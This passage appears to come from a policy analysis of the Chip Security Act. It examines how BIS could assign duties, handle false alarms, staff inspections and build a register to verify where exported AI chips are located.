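No single company can do the whole job. The table shows one way BIS could divide it.

| Company | Why it is needed | Duty BIS could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Controls the firmware and can register each chip's key | Supply the ping software and keep it secure |
| Server maker | Knows which chips are in which server | Record serial numbers and the first buyer |
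| Distributor or reseller | Knows the next buyer | Report the buyer and site, and write the checks into the sales contract |
| Data centre owner | Can switch machines on and let inspectors in | Keep chips answering and explain any failure |

With so many companies involved, each might assume that another had told BIS about a missing chip. To prevent this, CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be. BIS would still need to say who must act on an alert. It could require the owner to explain the failure and, if no explanation came in time, require the last seller to stop supplying that owner and tell BIS.

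In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects companies to have the information Commerce would request "readily available". That is reasonable for a server maker's shipping records but less so for a chip that has changed hands three times. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip's full paper trail, and would limit document checks to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

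#### Resale

BIS could hold the seller responsible for the chips until the buyer registered them and they passed a check at the new site. The seller would then have a reason to insist on the check before handing over the final paperwork. This would work poorly if a liquidator was selling a bankrupt company's servers. US law would still apply to the liquidator, but BIS might need the local government's help to enforce it.

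#### Repair

Chips also leave data centres for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, owners of 500,000 chips would replace about 2,250 a year, or nearly 190 a month.

A smuggler could claim that missing chips had been sent for repair. BIS could ask for a receipt from the repairer and accept the explanation for only a limited time, say 60 days. The owner would also have to register any replacement chip, because it would have a different serial number and key.

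### Defining a failed check

Each method needs its own definition of failure. A ping might fail if a chip sends no reply in a week, or if its fastest reply is too slow to rule out that the chip is in China. An audit might fail if a sampled chip is missing or does not turn on. An attestation fails if the company does not send it or cannot account for every chip.

The time allowed for repairs matters as much as how often the checks run. If BIS required weekly pings and gave owners 14 days to fix a problem, a chip that left just after answering a ping could be gone for 21 days before anyone had to report it. Switching to daily pings would reduce that to 15 days, while keeping weekly pings and halving the repair period would reduce it to 14. But a shorter repair period would produce more false alarms.

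### A hypothetical month of alerts

Suppose companies check the locations of 500,000 chips in a month. Smugglers have diverted 500 of them, or 0.1 per cent, and all of these fail the check. About 2,500 of the others, or 0.5 per cent, fail for innocent reasons such as a power cut or a badly configured firewall. BIS would receive about 3,000 alerts, and only about one in six would involve a diverted chip.

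If each alert took half a working day to resolve, 3,000 alerts would occupy about 75 people full time. Grouping the chips would reduce the work, but how much depends on why chips that weren't smuggled failed verification. The table assumes that each server holds eight chips and that smugglers take whole servers.

| What triggers an alert | Assumption about innocent failures | Innocent alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
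|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed chip | None needed | 2,500 | 500 | One in six |
| Any server with a failed chip | They affect whole servers | 312 | 63 | One in six |
| Any server with two or more failed chips | They affect chips at random | 43 | 63 | Six in ten |
| Any chip that still fails after two weeks | Nine in ten recover by then | 250 | 500 | Two in three |

If a power cut stops whole servers from responding, grouping alerts by server reduces their number by seven-eighths, which nine or ten people could handle, but the share of alerts that are real stays the same. If single chips fail at random, several unresponsive chips in one server are much more suspicious, and grouping removes most of the false alarms.

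Grouping alerts by site could reduce the work further. If the 2,500 innocent failures came from power cuts at five data centres and all 500 diverted chips came from a sixth, BIS would have six sites to ask about. But smugglers could take one server from each of 63 sites, and a rule that ignored small losses at each site would miss all of these thefts. BIS would do better to group the alerts for investigators while recording each missing chip, so that repeated small losses by the same owner or reseller would show up.

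### Staff, money and inspections

BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would provide the $450 million the administration requested. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the agency's resource gap.

In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad in fiscal 2026. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The Chip Security Act is designed to produce more leads for the unit's staff, who Kessler said already had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

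A year earlier, Kessler had told lawmakers that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The 25 officials may include other kinds of staff, so the number of export control officers may not have doubled.

In the early 2020s, BIS carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. There seems to be no public count of the foreign sites that hold American AI chips. If there were 2,000, visiting each one once a year would take more checks than BIS has usually made for all products combined. Each of the 25 officials abroad would have to make 80 visits a year on top of their other work. With 65 officials, each would have to make about 31.

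The quality of the existing checks is also a problem. In a May 2026 audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up violations. The findings concern checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023. A second OIG audit, in June 2026, concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce its controls on China and Hong Kong. Location verification would need the same skills in selection, record-keeping and follow-up, so hiring more people to follow the old procedures would not be enough.

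CBO estimates that the version of the bill approved in March 2026 would add work for ten full-time BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. CBO does not mention following up failed checks or inspecting data centres. In the example above, the alerts alone could occupy all ten employees, even if BIS grouped them by server. The estimate is plausible only if companies and auditors do most of the checking and resolve most of the false alarms.

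BIS may also struggle to plan for the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. About 9 per cent of its 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). According to CBO, a separate bill, H.R. 7003, would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service system, at pay close to that of senior officials. These experts could help BIS judge whether a chipmaker's ping software is secure.

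### A system to receive the reports

To interpret an alert, BIS would need a record linking each chip's serial number and key to its owner, site, required check and last result. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies upload documents and software checks them for inconsistencies, such as a buyer's paperwork covering fewer chips than the shipping records show.

GAO found that BIS kept information about licence applications in several classified and unclassified systems, which made it hard for other agencies to see everything relevant. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would authorise $25 million a year for four years to modernise BIS's computers. CBO's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) projects that almost none of that money would be spent in the first year. BIS could begin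 carrying out the mandate with a simple web form and a shared database, but staff would then have to do much of the matching by hand.

#### Confidentiality

ECRA's confidentiality rules limit what BIS may publish, but BIS might not be able to protect such a register from hackers. MeriTalk reported that when inspectors simulated a cyberattack on BIS, the agency did not notice until the inspectors deliberately set off alerts, and then failed to remove them from its networks.

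BIS could reduce the danger by collecting less. A location check does not require the names of a cloud company's customers, so BIS could keep those out of the register. A third party could hold the full list of sites and report only failed checks to BIS, although investigators would then have to ask for the rest. It could also keep Nvidia and AMD from learning where each other's customers are. Huizenga's June text would require Commerce to seek public comment on how companies should share the information securely.

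### Foreign laws and governments

Privacy law should be a modest obstacle to pings. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data, but a chip's serial number and response time do not usually identify anyone. Inspections are a bigger problem because the reports may name employees and the videos may show their faces. BIS could ask auditors to keep that material in Europe and send only their findings.

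Laws that require data to stay in a country are harder to satisfy. A landmark server inside the country could keep the detailed records there and send BIS a signed result showing only whether each chip passed. BIS would have to trust whoever ran the server, so it would need the right to inspect the server. China is the most difficult case because its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese buyer of a licensed H200 might therefore be unable to report to BIS even if it wanted to.

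Governments can also keep inspectors out, as Malaysian officials may have done to Nvidia's team in 2025. Blacklisting the buyer is slow, because BIS's 2022 policy allows 60 days before the Unverified List and another 60 before the Entity List. Blacklisting also punishes the buyer for its government's decision. BIS could instead ask each government in advance to admit auditors, and require pings in countries that refuse. Some governments might agree only if their own officials came along, which would make surprise inspections harder but would still be better than no visit.

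Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections under such agreements concentrated on individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using broader information about each country. BIS could do the same by comparing the register with customs records, electricity use and tips, since a smuggler's warehouse will not be on any list of approved sites.

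### Whether BIS could finish in a year

BIS's record with deadlines is mixed. In 2018, ECRA required it to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, but set no deadline. BIS asked for public comment on emerging technologies that November and on foundational ones only in August 2020. ECRA also required Commerce to act within 270 days, by May 2019, on a review of controls on countries under US arms embargoes. The rule that seems most clearly to have come from that review, on sales to military users in China, Russia and Venezuela, appeared almost a year late.

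BIS has moved faster when the administration wanted a rule. In March 2024, it first asked for comments on restricting Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, and it issued the final rule in January 2025. The Chip Security Act would require a similar pace, though the office responsible for the connected-car rule had received 104 new positions in 2023, according to GAO.

The November 2026 rule on remote access is a less useful precedent. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule runs to 132 pages and that Commerce issued it without prior public comment. But BIS had at most a part in writing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National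 Security Council.

That rule will also take up the same staff's time. Johnson reports that companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences. Many applications could therefore arrive just as BIS began its study of location checks. BIS was already processing licences more slowly after heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

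BIS could probably publish a rule within a year, but it is much less likely to have accredited auditors, a complete register and tested pings by then. The final rule and the mandate have the same deadline, so companies might have no time to prepare after seeing the final requirements. BIS could help by publishing technical specifications with the proposed rule, three months before the final one.

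Commerce could also start with methods that already exist. Large American cloud companies could submit attestations through a web form, and other buyers could use inspectors that BIS approved case by case. BIS could add ping-based location checks for new buyers once chipmakers had the software ready. The first verified shipment might then be a few hundred servers sent to an American company's data centre in Johor, followed six months later by the company's signed statement that all of them were still there.
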